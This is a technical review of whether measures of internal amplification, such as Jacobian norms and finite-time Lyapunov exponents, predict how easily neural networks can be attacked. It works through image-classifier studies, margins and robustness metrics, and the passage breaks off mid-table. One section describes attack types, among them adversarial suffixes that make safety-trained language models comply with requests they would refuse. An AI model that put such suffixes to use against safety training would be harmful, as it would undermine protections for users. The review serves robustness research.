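# Internal amplification of small perturbations as a predictor of how exploitable a neural network is

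## What amplification means and how it could predict an attack

A neural network computes its output in stages called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using stored weights, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the result on. An image classifier turns pixel values into one score per category, and a language model turns text into one score for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. These scores are called logits, and in the simplest setting the option with the highest logit is the network's decision.

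A small change to one of the numbers a network computes along the way may fade over the next few layers, or it may grow until a different option scores highest. This growth is called amplification. It became a security question in the early 2010s, when several research groups found that image classifiers would switch to a wrong answer after changes to the picture that a person would not notice.

If networks that amplify more were easier to attack, developers could test for exploitability with little computing. Measuring amplification takes a modest number of passes through the network, whereas attacking it properly takes a lot of computing and can still miss an attack that someone else finds later. But showing that small changes grow is not enough to show that an attacker can use that growth. There are several gaps between the two, and most become clear once the terms are defined.

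### Activations, Jacobians and gain

A network's activation at a given layer is the vector of numbers it computes there. A language model has one activation per layer for each token position. Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which each block adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream. An attention block moves information between token positions, then a feed-forward block works on each position separately.

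Each block adds its output to the stream, so a perturbation to the stream also passes the block unchanged. A block's gain is the size of the resulting change divided by the size of the perturbation that caused it. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) bounds the gain of a block that computes x + φ(x) at 1 plus the largest gain of φ. The 1 comes from the unchanged copy of the perturbation, which persists unless the change in φ(x) cancels it.

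For very small perturbations, the gain can be computed from the map's Jacobian J, the matrix of partial derivatives, which measure how each output changes when each input changes slightly. A small perturbation δ comes out as roughly Jδ. J turns the sphere of all perturbations of length 1 into an ellipsoid, and the half-lengths of the ellipsoid's axes are the singular values of J. The largest singular value, called the spectral norm, is the gain along the most amplified direction.

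The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries, or equivalently of its squared singular values. It describes average sensitivity, whereas the spectral norm describes the worst case. *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (Novak, Bahri and colleagues, 2018) shows that if every input coordinate receives independent Gaussian noise of the same small variance, the expected squared change in the output is that variance times the squared Frobenius norm. Dividing the Frobenius norm by the square root of the input dimension therefore gives the root-mean-square gain over random directions.

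Singular values are the right tool for measuring amplification because eigenvalues can mislead. The matrix with rows (0.5, 10) and (0, 0.5) has only the eigenvalue 0.5, which suggests shrinkage, yet it stretches one direction about tenfold. Such matrices are called non-normal. In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) computed full Jacobians for three large language models and found that those of early layers were strongly non-normal, while those of later layers were close to symmetric.

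For a deep network, the chain rule gives J = J_L ⋯ J₂J₁, the product of the layers' Jacobians with the first layer on the right. *Finite-time Lyapunov exponents of deep neural networks* (Storm, Linander and colleagues, 2023) writes each factor in a plain feed-forward network as the layer's weight matrix multiplied by a diagonal matrix containing the slope of the nonlinear function at each neuron. These slopes depend on the input, so the Jacobian does too, and the same network can be much more sensitive at one prompt than at another.

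The gains of successive layers multiply, so ten layers that each stretch a perturbation by a factor of 1.2 make it about 6.2 times larger, while ten layers with a gain of 0.8 shrink it to about a tenth of its original size. To compare networks, or parts of networks, of different depths, researchers divide the logarithm of the total gain by the number of layers. The result is called the finite-time Lyapunov exponent (FTLE), and it is positive when the perturbation grows. The name comes from the study of chaotic systems, where the exponent measures how fast two nearby trajectories separate over time. In a network, depth takes the place of time.

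In chaos theory, the exponent is a limit over infinitely many steps, and *Lyapunov spectrum of random neural networks (2026)* states the conditions under which that limit exists. A transformer has a few dozen layers, so only the finite-time version is available, as Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) note in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*. This matters little for security. Storm and colleagues point out that the infinite limit is the same for every input, while the finite-time exponent varies between inputs, and that variation might distinguish fragile inputs from sturdy ones. However, according to *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs* (2026), an exponent calculated over a short time can depend heavily on the initial conditions chosen for the calculation.

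Measurements of amplification in language models can mislead in two more ways. First, the norm of the residual stream tends to grow with depth, so part of any measured growth in a perturbation is just the whole stream growing. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) corrects for this by measuring stretching relative to the growth of the stream's norm. Second, Ostrow and colleagues show that a Jacobian averaged over many prompts need not behave like the Jacobian for any of them. If two prompts each give a gain of 6 along some direction but with outputs of opposite sign, the average matrix has a gain of zero there. Averaging the gains instead of the matrices avoids this problem.

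A Jacobian describes a function at a single point, whereas the Lipschitz constant is the largest gain between any two inputs. A local Lipschitz constant is the largest gain between any two inputs within a neighbourhood. Luo and colleagues note that standard attention has no finite global constant, because its possible gain keeps rising with the size of its input. For transformers, then, only local constants are very informative unless the architecture is changed.

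Both norms can be estimated without writing out the Jacobian, which between two residual streams of width 4,096 would have almost 17 million entries for a single token position. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) gives the usual shortcut for the Frobenius norm, which is to multiply several random vectors by the Jacobian and average the squared lengths of the results. The spectral norm can be estimated by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the Jacobian and then its transpose until it settles on the most amplified direction. Another method avoids derivatives by adding a small perturbation and measuring the resulting change. *Diagnosing JEPA World Models with Action-Conditioned Predictive Consistency* (2026) used both derivative-based and perturbation-based estimates on models that predict the results of actions. Both showed lower sensitivity on every task after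 training with noisy inputs.

### One direction in a thousand

Suppose a map has two layers that act on vectors with 1,000 entries. Each layer stretches the same direction by √6, about 2.45, and halves the other 999. After both layers, the gain is 6 along the stretched direction and 0.25 along the others.

The spectral norm is 6, so the largest FTLE is ln(6)/2, or about 0.90 per layer, which makes the map strongly unstable by this measure. The squared Frobenius norm is 36 + 999 × 0.0625, or about 98.4. Dividing by 1,000 and taking the square root gives a root-mean-square gain of 0.31, so by this second measure the map is stable and shrinks perturbations to less than a third of their size.

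Both numbers are correct. A random direction in 1,000 dimensions has only about 3% of its length along any one chosen axis, so random noise barely perturbs the most amplified direction. Testing more random directions barely helps, because the largest gain in a million draws would typically be just under 1. An attacker who can compute the Jacobian can find the direction with a gain of 6 directly. Real image classifiers show the same mismatch between random and chosen perturbations. A similar imbalance is plausible in language models, since Fernando and Guitchounts found that training creates a bottleneck that funnels perturbations into a small fraction of the residual stream's effective dimensions.

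The example also depends on both layers stretching the *same* direction. If the second layer's special direction were at right angles to the first's, the largest overall gain would be 2.45 × 0.5, or about 1.2. Multiplying the two spectral norms would still give 6, which is why bounds computed this way tend to be loose.

### From gain to a flipped decision

A large change inside the network does not necessarily change its decision, which is the attacker's goal. The change must also overcome the margin, the gap between the top two logits. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) criticizes the interchangeable use of "margin" for the gap between output scores and for the distance to the decision boundary, either in input space or at a hidden layer. The gap between scores takes one forward pass to compute. An attacker cares about the distance to the boundary,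 which nobody can compute exactly for a large network.

To estimate the smallest perturbation that flips the decision, let m be the margin and g its gradient, the vector of derivatives of the margin with respect to the input. A small perturbation δ changes the margin to about m + g·δ, and the decision flips when this reaches zero. For a δ of fixed length, the margin falls most when δ points directly against g, where g·δ equals minus the length of g times the length of δ. So the shortest perturbation that flips the decision points directly against the gradient and has a length of roughly m divided by the norm of g. With a margin of 2 and a gradient norm of 5, that length is about 0.4.

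*Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* (Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues, 2018) derives this formula for other ways of measuring the size of a perturbation, and applies it at hidden layers by taking the gradient with respect to the activation there. If the attacker can change each pixel by only a limited amount, the denominator is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. For example, suppose an image has 10,000 pixel values, each with a gradient entry of 0.01, and the margin is 2. Each pixel has little influence, but the entries sum to 100, so changing every pixel by 0.02 is enough to close the margin. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, that is about five of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. If there are more than two categories, one repeats the estimate for each rival category and keeps the smallest result, because the easiest rival to reach is not always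 the one with the second-highest score.

The formula is exact for a linear model, as *Evading classifiers in discrete domains with provable optimality guarantees* (2018) shows. For deep networks, it assumes that the gradient stays constant as the perturbation grows. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) tested the same kind of linear prediction, applied to the training loss instead of the margin, and found that it closely matched experiments. Those experiments used small perturbations of images, for which the assumption is most likely to hold.

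A Lipschitz constant gives a guarantee rather than an estimate. Luo and colleagues prove that no perturbation shorter than m/(√2·K) can change the decision, where m is the gap between the top two logits and K is the Lipschitz constant of the logits. The √2 accounts for the top logit falling while its rival rises. With m = 2 and K = 5, the guaranteed radius is about 0.28. The shortest perturbation that changes the decision may be much longer, since K describes the worst case.

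The formula also shows why gain alone predicts little. Suppose one model has a gradient norm of 5 and a margin of 2, and another has a gradient norm of 50 and a margin of 40. The second amplifies ten times as much, yet an attacker needs a perturbation of length 0.8 to change its decision, compared with 0.4 for the first. Similarly, multiplying the final layer's weights and biases by ten makes every logit, margin and gradient ten times larger but does not change the model's decisions or the distance an attacker has to cover.

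The same thing can happen inside a network. *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues, 2018) describes multiplying one layer's weights by a constant and dividing the next layer's by the same constant. With the common ReLU nonlinearity, which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones alone, the network classifies everything as before, but distances at the hidden layer change. The paper corrects for this by dividing the distances by the spread of the activations. Any comparison of gain between layers or models needs a correction like this.

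The direction of amplification matters as much as its scale. If the decision in the earlier 1,000-dimensional map depends only on the output of the special direction, with a margin of 3, a perturbation of length 0.5 flips it. If the decision depends instead on one of the other 999 outputs, with the same margin, the attacker needs a perturbation of length 12. The spectral norm is 6 in both cases. Exploitability depends on amplification *towards the decision boundary*, and a network can amplify a great deal in directions that don't affect any decision.

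### Three kinds of attack and the access each needs

An adversarial suffix is a string optimised so that adding it to the end of a prompt makes a safety-trained model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. An ordinary user has enough access to use one, but finding one usually requires gradients computed from the weights of the target model or a similar, openly available model, or else a great many queries.

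The mathematics above fits this kind of attack the least well of the three, because text can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts. Swapping one token replaces an entire input vector, and the gradient may change completely over that jump. Luo and colleagues observe that the usual norms do not apply directly to text, and they use edit distance instead, the number of characters one must insert, delete or replace. The model's decision is also hard to pin to a single point, since a refusal runs over many tokens, so the logit gap at the first word of the reply is only a stand-in for the margin.

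Fault injection means deliberately corrupting stored weights or intermediate values, usually by flipping bits. A real attacker needs a way to disturb the memory of the machine that runs the model, through physical access or other software on the same hardware, and is far more effective when they know which bits to target. Researchers mostly imitate the faults in software. The margin formula also applies to weight changes if one takes the gradient with respect to the weights. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) treats the margin as a function of both the input and the weights, and looks for weight changes that push it below zero. But a bit flip can cause a large change, because flipping one bit in the exponent of a stored number can multiply it by many orders of magnitude. A corrupted weight also stays corrupted for every later user until someone reloads the model.

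An activation-level attack changes a model's activations while the model runs. The attacker needs control of the code that runs the model, which anyone has after downloading a model but almost nobody outside the company has over a hosted one. Someone with that much access could often retrain the model instead, so the attack is somewhat artificial as a threat. It is still the cleanest of the three as an experiment, because the experimenter chooses the layer, direction and exact length of the perturbation, which are the quantities in the theory.

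### What would count as prediction

Exploitability is how easily an attacker with a specified level of access can cause a harmful change in a network's behaviour. Experimenters measure it as the attack's success rate or as the smallest perturbation that works. A number can predict exploitability only if it is computed before the attack and is informative about the outcome. It also matters a good deal what the number is meant to rank.

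Ranking models would help a developer choose between two of them, ranking layers would help someone decide where to place a monitor, and ranking inputs would help a service flag risky requests. Success at one ranking does not imply success at the others. Layer rankings are especially easy to misinterpret. A change at an early layer passes through more later layers, so gain to the output can vary with depth for that reason alone, and a metric that appears to predict which layers are vulnerable may only reflect the number of layers that follow.

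A researcher could compute a spectral norm, a Frobenius norm and an FTLE, each at several layers and with several normalisations, and report whichever fits best. With twenty independent metrics that are unrelated to exploitability, the chance that at least one passes a 5% significance test is about 64%. Jiang and colleagues guarded against this kind of error when predicting how much worse a network does on new data than on its training data. They fitted their formula to 90% of a pool of trained networks, scored it on the remaining 10%, and repeated this over ten splits. A metric for exploitability should be tested in the same way, on models, layers or inputs that were not used to choose it.

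The predictor also has to stay accurate against an attacker who knows about it. CLEVER, a robustness score that estimates a local Lipschitz constant from gradient norms at randomly sampled points near an input, can overestimate robustness. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, put a staircase function in front of a fragile network. The staircase rounds each input value to one of 255 levels per unit, and the network works almost as before. But the staircase is flat nearly everywhere, so the sampled gradients are zero and CLEVER gives the network a very high robustness score. The problem remains when steep ramps replace the steps, even though the function then meets the conditions of the theory.

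Researchers call this gradient masking, and it can arise by accident when neurons saturate and their slopes round to zero. An attack that relies on gradients fails for the same reason the metric does, so both make the network look more robust than it is. An attacker who computes gradients with the staircase removed still succeeds. A correlation between low measured gain and failed attacks therefore proves little until someone has tried attacks designed for that particular model. Measuring gain with perturbations larger than a step, as well as with derivatives, would detect this form of masking.

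Finally, the metric has to beat a simple baseline. For inputs, the natural one is the logit margin alone, which is a strong predictor and takes only one forward pass. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) examined image classifiers already trained to resist attack. It estimated the distance to the decision boundary for all 10,000 test images by running an attack that searches for the nearest boundary point. The logit margin correlated with that distance at up to 0.86, though the correlation was clearly weaker in two of the models. The study was restricted to robustly trained models because almost every image in an ordinary classifier is vulnerable at the usual attack sizes, which leaves little to rank.

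A low Lipschitz constant does not ensure a good ranking by margin, as Ngnawé and colleagues also point out, because the gain can still vary between inputs below that cap. By the first-order formula, the margin alone ranks inputs correctly if their gradient norms are similar. Measured amplification therefore adds the most information when those norms differ widely across inputs.

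## Jacobian norms and attacks on image classifiers

Researchers who studied the early attacks on image classifiers often blamed large Lipschitz constants, as *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness* (Liang and Huang, 2020) recounts. Some based defences on this explanation. Parseval networks (2017), for instance, kept each layer's weight matrix close to orthogonal, because an orthogonal matrix never lengthens a vector.

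Nobody can compute the exact Lipschitz constant of a large network, so researchers turned to two substitutes. One is the norm of the Jacobian at particular images, which describes the whole network near those images. The other is the norm of each layer's weights, which requires no images. The Jacobian norm has been the better predictor of fragility, though much of the evidence concerns ordinary mistakes rather than attacks.

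### Sensitivity and ordinary mistakes

Novak and colleagues trained 335,671 fully connected networks with randomly chosen widths, depths, nonlinearities and training methods. To make the networks comparable, they kept only those that had learned their training images perfectly or almost perfectly. This left 2,160 networks for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and 2,097 for CIFAR-100, the 100-category version.

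For each network, the researchers computed the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian from the pixels to the class probabilities at every test image, then averaged the results. The probabilities come from the softmax function, which exponentiates the logits and rescales the results to add up to 1. The average norm rose with the generalisation gap, the difference between a network's accuracy on its training images and on new ones. When the researchers changed one thing at a time, training on random labels raised both the norm and the gap, while adding shifted and flipped copies of the images lowered both.

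The norm also depended heavily on the input. Novak and colleagues trained a 20-layer network on handwritten digits 128 times, then measured the norm along a loop through image space that passed through three training digits. The norm dropped sharply near each digit and rose again in between, especially when the three digits were different. On random loops, far from any real digit, it stayed roughly constant. A norm measured at random inputs is therefore a poor guide to the norm at real images. Measuring only at real images may be a bigger problem for security, because an attacker pushes an image away from the training data, possibly into a region where the gain is higher.

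The softmax adds a further complication. If the network assigns probability p to the correct category, the Jacobian row for that category has a norm roughly proportional to p(1 − p). This factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5, but only about 0.01 when p is 0.99 or 0.01. Confident mistakes therefore look as stable as confident correct answers. Novak and colleagues found some misclassified images with norms many orders of magnitude below those of correctly classified ones, although the images with the highest norms were mostly misclassified.

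The relationship was weaker in convolutional networks, the usual design for images at the time. *Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity* (Forouzesh, Salehi and Thiran, 2020) tested the same norm on four convolutional architectures and found a correlation of only 0.116 with the loss on test images. The Jacobian of the logits gave a correlation of 0.414, and the variance of the change in the logits after adding noise to the image gave 0.648. Novak and colleagues, however, found the logit version of the Jacobian less predictive in their fully connected networks. The best place to measure sensitivity seems to depend on the architecture, or perhaps on whether one is predicting loss or the gap in accuracy.

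Neither study tested attacks, and both describe their measurements as average-case sensitivity. A classifier can do very well on average and still be trivial to attack. One of the ResNet-18 networks that Liang and Huang trained labelled 94.3% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, but its accuracy fell to practically zero when an attacker could change each pixel by 4/255 of the brightness range.

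### Attacking through a hidden layer

In *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017) built an attack from the Jacobian J of a chosen hidden layer's activation with respect to the input pixels. They looked for the perturbation that the layers up to that one amplify most.

If length is measured with the Euclidean norm, this perturbation is the top singular vector of J and its gain is the spectral norm. Khrulkov and Oseledets allowed other norms. Their (p, q)-singular vector is the v that maximizes ‖Jv‖_q subject to ‖v‖_p = 1, where the q-norm is the q-th root of the sum of the entries' absolute values, each raised to the power q. The corresponding singular value is the gain measured in these norms. They set p to infinity, which limits the largest change to any single pixel, and q to 10, which puts most of the weight on the activation entries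 that change most.

To find one perturbation that would work on many images, they maximised its total effect over a sample of 64. This is the same as finding the singular vector of the matrix made by stacking the 64 Jacobians. For one early layer of the classifier VGG-19, that matrix would fill about 30 terabytes, but the calculation needs only its products with vectors.

The perturbations were tested on 50,000 images from ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, and changed no pixel by more than 10 steps out of 255. The fooling rate is the share of images whose predicted category changes. On VGG-19, the best perturbation had a fooling rate of 60%, or about 63% with q set to 5. With only 16 sample images, the rate was still 56%. An earlier method needed roughly 3,000 images to reach similar rates.

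The calculation never uses the network's final decision. It only makes a hidden activation change as much as possible, and the change then carries through to the output often enough to alter most predictions. This is good evidence that an attacker can exploit internal amplification. It does not follow that more amplification means more vulnerability, and the paper's own figures for two networks suggest otherwise:

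| Layer | VGG-16: singular value | VGG-16: fooling rate | VGG-19: singular value | VGG-19: fooling rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block 2, pooling | 1,166 | 52% | 785 | 60% |
| Block 3, convolution 1 | 2,200 | 39% | 1,275 | 33% |
| Block 3, convolution 2 | 3,147 | 50% | 1,601 | 50% |
| Block 3, convolution 3 | 6,283 | 50% | 3,064 | 52% |

In both networks, the layer with the *smallest* singular value gave the most effective perturbation. The correlation between singular value and fooling rate is 0.18 for VGG-16, 0.02 for VGG-19 and −0.03 for the four layers reported for ResNet50, a third network. Four layers are too few to establish much, but there is no sign that the singular value ranks layers usefully. Depth is part of the problem, because the singular value tends to grow with the number of layers between the image and the chosen layer. A Lyapunov exponent would partly correct for this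 but still leave out everything that happens between the hidden layer and the decision.

Khrulkov and Oseledets found comparisons between whole networks more promising. ResNet50 had much smaller singular values than the two VGG networks, and its highest fooling rate was also lower, at 44%. They also say that VGG-19 generally has larger singular values than VGG-16, which would match its higher fooling rate, but VGG-19 has smaller values at all four layers in their table. The only remaining contrast is between ResNet50 and the VGG networks, and it is hard to interpret because ResNet50 rescales its activations between layers and the standard VGG networks do not.

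The result hardest to reconcile with the predictive claim comes from testing perturbations computed from one network on another. The perturbation computed from VGG-19 fooled VGG-16 on 60% of images, compared with 52% for VGG-16's own perturbation. It also fooled ResNet50 on 47% of images, compared with 44% for ResNet50's own. If a network's largest gain determined how easily it could be fooled, the perturbation tailored to that gain should have fooled it most often. Khrulkov and Oseledets suggest that the perturbations work by adding edge-like patterns, which disrupt features that many classifiers learn.

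In *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack* (2024), Kuvshinova, Tsymboi and Oseledets repeated the attack on nine newer ImageNet models, including two vision transformers. With the same limit per pixel and 256 sample images, fooling rates ranged from 13% for EfficientNetB3 to 50% for ResNet101, with 26% and 31% for the two transformers. A sparse version, which changed only 5% of the pixels but could change them drastically, reached about 95% on ResNet101. The attack again worked best when it targeted layers near the input.

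But for most of the models, low values of q worked better than high ones, the opposite of the 2017 paper's finding on VGG-19. A low q measures the total change across the whole activation, and a high q measures mainly the largest changes, so tuning q for each model also changes what "most amplified" means. Kuvshinova and colleagues tuned it on separate validation images, which is sound practice for an attack, but a predictor is much less useful if it has to be defined using attack results. They also suggest that EfficientNet resists the attack because its design limits the flow of gradients. If so, its low fooling rate may partly reflect gradient masking.

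### Adding the model's confidence

A more recent metric takes the network's confidence into account. *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how quickly a small perturbation changes the predicted probabilities. It starts from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For a small perturbation δ of an image x, the divergence between the old and new predictions is about ½ δᵀF(x)δ, where F(x) is the Fisher information matrix.

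The matrix F is a weighted average over categories. Each category contributes the gradient of its log-probability with respect to the pixels, multiplied by that gradient's transpose, and its weight is its predicted probability. The metric is the spectral norm of F, which measures how sensitive the prediction is to the perturbation that changes it fastest.

The metric F is related to the Jacobian J of the logits by F = JᵀBJ, where B = diag(p) − ppᵀ depends only on the vector of probabilities p. The spectral norm of F is therefore at most 2 max p_k(1 − p_k) times the squared spectral norm of J. In effect, the metric is a squared gain that is scaled down when the network is confident.

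With two categories, the metric is exactly p(1 − p)‖g‖², where g is the gradient of the margin. A margin of 2 and a gradient norm of 5 give p = 0.88 and a metric of about 2.6. Multiplying the final layer by ten lowers the metric to about 0.000005, roughly 500,000 times less, without changing the distance an attacker has to cover. Unlike a bare Jacobian norm, the metric takes the margin into account and is lower when the margin is large, but this can make an overconfident network look robust.

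Zhang and colleagues put four architectures through adversarial training, which meant training them on images attacked with the Carlini and Wagner (CW) method. CW searches for a small perturbation that changes the network's answer. They then used 500 CIFAR-10 images to measure the success rates of CW and projected gradient descent (PGD), which increases the network's loss step by step while keeping every pixel within 8/255 of its original value.

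| Model | Spectral norm of F | CW success | PGD success |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 2.18 | 54.6% | 94.8% |
| ResNet18 | 0.77 | 23.0% | 89.2% |
| ViT-B-16 (a transformer) | 0.61 | 39.4% | 97.0% |
| VGG16 | 0.09 | 14.3% | 56.0% |

VGG16 has by far the lowest norm and was the hardest to attack by either method. The norm matches the attack results less well for the other three models: the transformer has the second-lowest norm, but PGD succeeded against it most often. A second version of the metric, which averages the reciprocal of the norm, puts all four models in the same order as CW does. A random ordering of four models would do that one time in 24, and two versions of the metric and two attacks gave several chances for a match. An ordinary Lipschitz estimate also ranks the models the same way as the norm of F, so including information about confidence did not change the ranking in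 this comparison.

The paper reports a strong correlation between its metric and adversarial vulnerability, but it gives no correlation coefficient for attack success. Its only coefficients (Pearson, 0.80 to 0.90) compare the metric with a robustness measure based on the Lipschitz constant, which is another measure of sensitivity.

Zhang and colleagues set the PGD results aside because they had trained the models against a different attack, but a real attacker can also use an attack that the training didn't target. Adversarial training of ResNet18 reduced the metric by 66% and the success rate of CW, the attack it targeted, by 68%. PGD still succeeded on 87% of images, so the metric badly overstated the protection against PGD.

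The metric predicted attack success less well across datasets. ResNet18's value was 5.95 on chest X-rays and 1.11 on ImageNet, but the CW attack succeeded on 37% of the X-rays and 95% of the ImageNet images. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the metric reflects the data as well as the model.

They also ranked the four architectures from theory alone, by multiplying upper bounds on the gain of each layer. VGG16 ranked as the second most fragile, but in the experiments it was the most robust of the four against both attacks.

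### Why large layer norms need not hurt

Liang and Huang had already explained why layer norms can mislead in this way. They showed that a network with large layer norms doesn't always have a large Lipschitz constant as a whole, and that a large Lipschitz constant doesn't always mean the network's output changes sharply near real images. The usual argument that large layer norms make a network easy to attack relies on both steps.

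For the first step, suppose one layer multiplies the first entry of its input by 1,000 and sets the rest to zero, and the next layer does the same with the second entry. Both layers have large norms, but their combined output is always zero. For the second step, Liang and Huang proved that a network can resist every attack up to a given size and still have an arbitrarily large Lipschitz constant, provided that images of different categories lie more than twice that size apart, which leaves room for the function to be steep where no attacked image can reach.

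They then trained four convolutional architectures on CIFAR-10 with several methods that keep layer norms small, and attacked them with AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks. Every network failed almost completely at a perturbation size of 4/255, so they compared the networks at 1/255. The RegNet model classified 34.8% of images correctly under attack when trained without any of these methods, and did worse in all 20 settings that restricted its norms. ResNet-18 scored 37.0% without restriction and between 14.5% and 44.1% with it, and the tightest cap on singular values gave the best result. Smaller norms sometimes helped, but not consistently.

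The methods may not have lowered the gain, because in some runs the batch normalisation layers, which rescale activations, grew enormously as the other layers shrank. Liang and Huang therefore repeated part of the experiment with a cap on those layers too, and accuracy under attack stayed about the same. They also examined networks that had become much more robust through three kinds of adversarial training. The layer norms of these networks were similar to or larger than those of ordinary networks.

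A natural explanation is that margins can grow along with the norms. Doubling every weight in an eight-layer ReLU network without bias terms multiplies the product of the layer norms by 2⁸ = 256. The margin and its gradient grow by the same factor, so the distance to the decision boundary stays the same.

Training encourages this kind of growth because the usual loss keeps falling as the margin widens, even after the network classifies every training image correctly. Adversarial training may encourage it further. If a network's output stays confident and steady around every image of a cat or a dog, it has to change steeply somewhere between the two classes, which requires large weights.

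The same reasoning explains how shrinking the norms can make a network easier to attack. If a penalty on the weights cuts the gradient norm by 30% but halves the margin, the estimated distance to the boundary falls by 29%, even though the network amplifies perturbations less.

Liang and Huang explain this slightly differently, in terms of local Lipschitz constants. They suggest that a network with restricted weights may have to give up some flatness around real images to stay accurate. They did not measure margins, so it remains unclear whether lost margin or lost flatness harmed their networks. Recording the margin and its gradient at each test image would settle this, and would require one forward pass and one backward pass for each rival category.

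## Lyapunov exponents and the decision boundary

If a classifier has to change steeply somewhere between its categories, a map of its gain across the input space should show where. Physicists use finite-time Lyapunov exponents to draw such maps for moving fluids, and several research groups have applied the method to neural networks. *Lyapunov exponent analysis for multilayer neural networks* (Kondo, Sunada and Niiyama, 2021) was among the first papers to use it on classifiers.

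In a fluid, points with high exponents often form thin ridges, and particles that start on opposite sides of a ridge end up in different parts of the flow. In a network, depth corresponds to time and the activation to the particle's position. The largest exponent at an input is ln(σ₁)/L, where σ₁ is the spectral norm of the product of the L layers' Jacobians, and the matching singular vector gives the direction of greatest stretching.

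In a language model, either each layer or each generated token can count as a time step. According to *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, nobody has measured the Lyapunov exponent along the token sequence.

### Ridges between the classes

Storm and colleagues first trained fully connected networks on 40,000 points in a plane to output 1 on one side of a circle and −1 on the other, with an accuracy of at least 98%. The largest Lyapunov exponent was highest in a ridge along the circle. In deep networks, the direction of greatest stretching was perpendicular to this ridge. The pattern was clearest in narrow, deep networks, which move points of the same class closer together and the two classes farther apart.

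The height of the ridge depends on the training data. The output has to change by about 2 over the gap between neighbouring points of opposite classes, so if that gap is 0.01, the gain there must be about 200. Fitting the data requires no more gain than this. Storm and colleagues found that the total growth on the ridge levelled off as they added layers, and that it was higher when the points were packed more densely.

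The exponent can therefore be smaller in a deeper network even when the total gain is the same. A total gain of 200 corresponds to an exponent of about 1.3 per layer over 4 layers, but only 0.33 over 16.

The researchers then studied a network with 16 hidden layers of 20 neurons each that classified 98.88% of handwritten digit images correctly. The exponents were small or negative in the middle of each digit's cluster and clearly positive between clusters. Test images with higher exponents were misclassified more often. Their predictions were also more uncertain, as measured by averaging the outputs of ten networks trained from different starting weights. Storm and colleagues report similar results for CIFAR-10.

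They also tracked the exponent during an attack that altered an image of a 9 until the network classified it as a 4. The exponent was small at first, rose as the image approached the boundary and fell again on the other side. The direction of the attack correlated with the direction of greatest stretching, so the exponent calculation detects something that attackers use.

But the attack started in a region where the network was insensitive to small changes, so a low exponent at the original image did not mean the image was safe. A monitor that flagged high exponents might catch an attack that stopped just past the boundary, but it would probably miss one that went further.

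Prabhu, Desai and Whaley (2018), in *On Lyapunov exponents and adversarial perturbations*, used a different exponent to detect attacked images. They treated the pixels of each image as a time series and found that the exponents of this series helped to separate attacked images from ordinary ones. Because these exponents are computed from the image alone, they would be the same for any network. Kent (2022), in *Chaos Theory and Adversarial Robustness*, objects to classifying images this way because the exponent of one input means little without those of similar inputs, and an image that has already been attacked is not necessarily more sensitive to a further attack.

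### Why a ridge is not a defect

Even a perfect classifier has to change its output between classes, so a ridge is not in itself a weakness. An attacker benefits when the boundary runs close to images that are unambiguous to a person, so vulnerability depends on their distance from the ridge rather than the ridge's height.

A high exponent at an input can still be a useful warning that a decision boundary is near. But the logit margin gives a similar warning with less compute, and the exponent's correlation with errors and uncertainty doesn't show that it adds any information beyond the margin.

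Averaging the exponent over inputs doesn't give a good score for a whole model. Storm and colleagues found that training moved the exponents of narrow networks towards a distribution centred on zero, largely regardless of the starting weights. The positive exponents at the boundaries balance the negative ones inside the classes, so a robust network and a fragile one could have the same average.

The ridges faded as the networks got wider, because the exponents everywhere else rose to the same level. Very wide networks can classify well even if their hidden weights are random and only the output weights are trained, so their accuracy depends less on forming a ridge. The width at which the ridges fade grows roughly exponentially with depth.

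Storm and colleagues suggest that the loss of ridges may explain why wider networks resist attacks better. If they are right, networks with higher exponents over most of the input space are harder to attack, the opposite of what one would expect if amplification predicted exploitability.

### When the ridge is missing or misplaced

The experiments did not establish whether the highest exponents always lie on the boundary. Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki (2026), in *Dynamics to decision*, worked this out for a case that can be solved exactly. In this case, each class forms a round Gaussian cloud, the clouds are equally large and equally common, and the classifier has learned the best possible solution. Whether high exponents form a ridge along the boundary depends on where in the network one stops measuring.

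With two classes, the boundary is the line halfway between the clouds. Let r be an input's distance from that line, negative on the first class's side, and let α be the distance between the clouds' centres divided by the clouds' variance. The correct probability of the second class is p = 1/(1 + e^(−αr)), and its gain is αp(1 − p). The gain is largest on the boundary, where it equals α/4, and falls away on both sides, so the exponent of the probabilities has a ridge along the boundary.

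The ridge can vanish at the logit, one step before the probability. A network trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, learns the logit αr, which has the same gain α everywhere. A network whose raw output is trained towards −1 and 1 with squared error instead learns 2p − 1, whose gain again has a ridge. Both networks make identical decisions. Storm and colleagues trained their circle networks with squared error, which may partly explain why the ridges were so clear.

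In the cross-entropy case, the ridge in the probabilities comes entirely from the factor p(1 − p), which is just a measure of how unsure the classifier is. The exponent adds nothing to the margin here. It can also point the wrong way. Consider an input at distance 1 from the boundary:

| α | Gain at the input | Gain on the boundary | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.5 | 1 |
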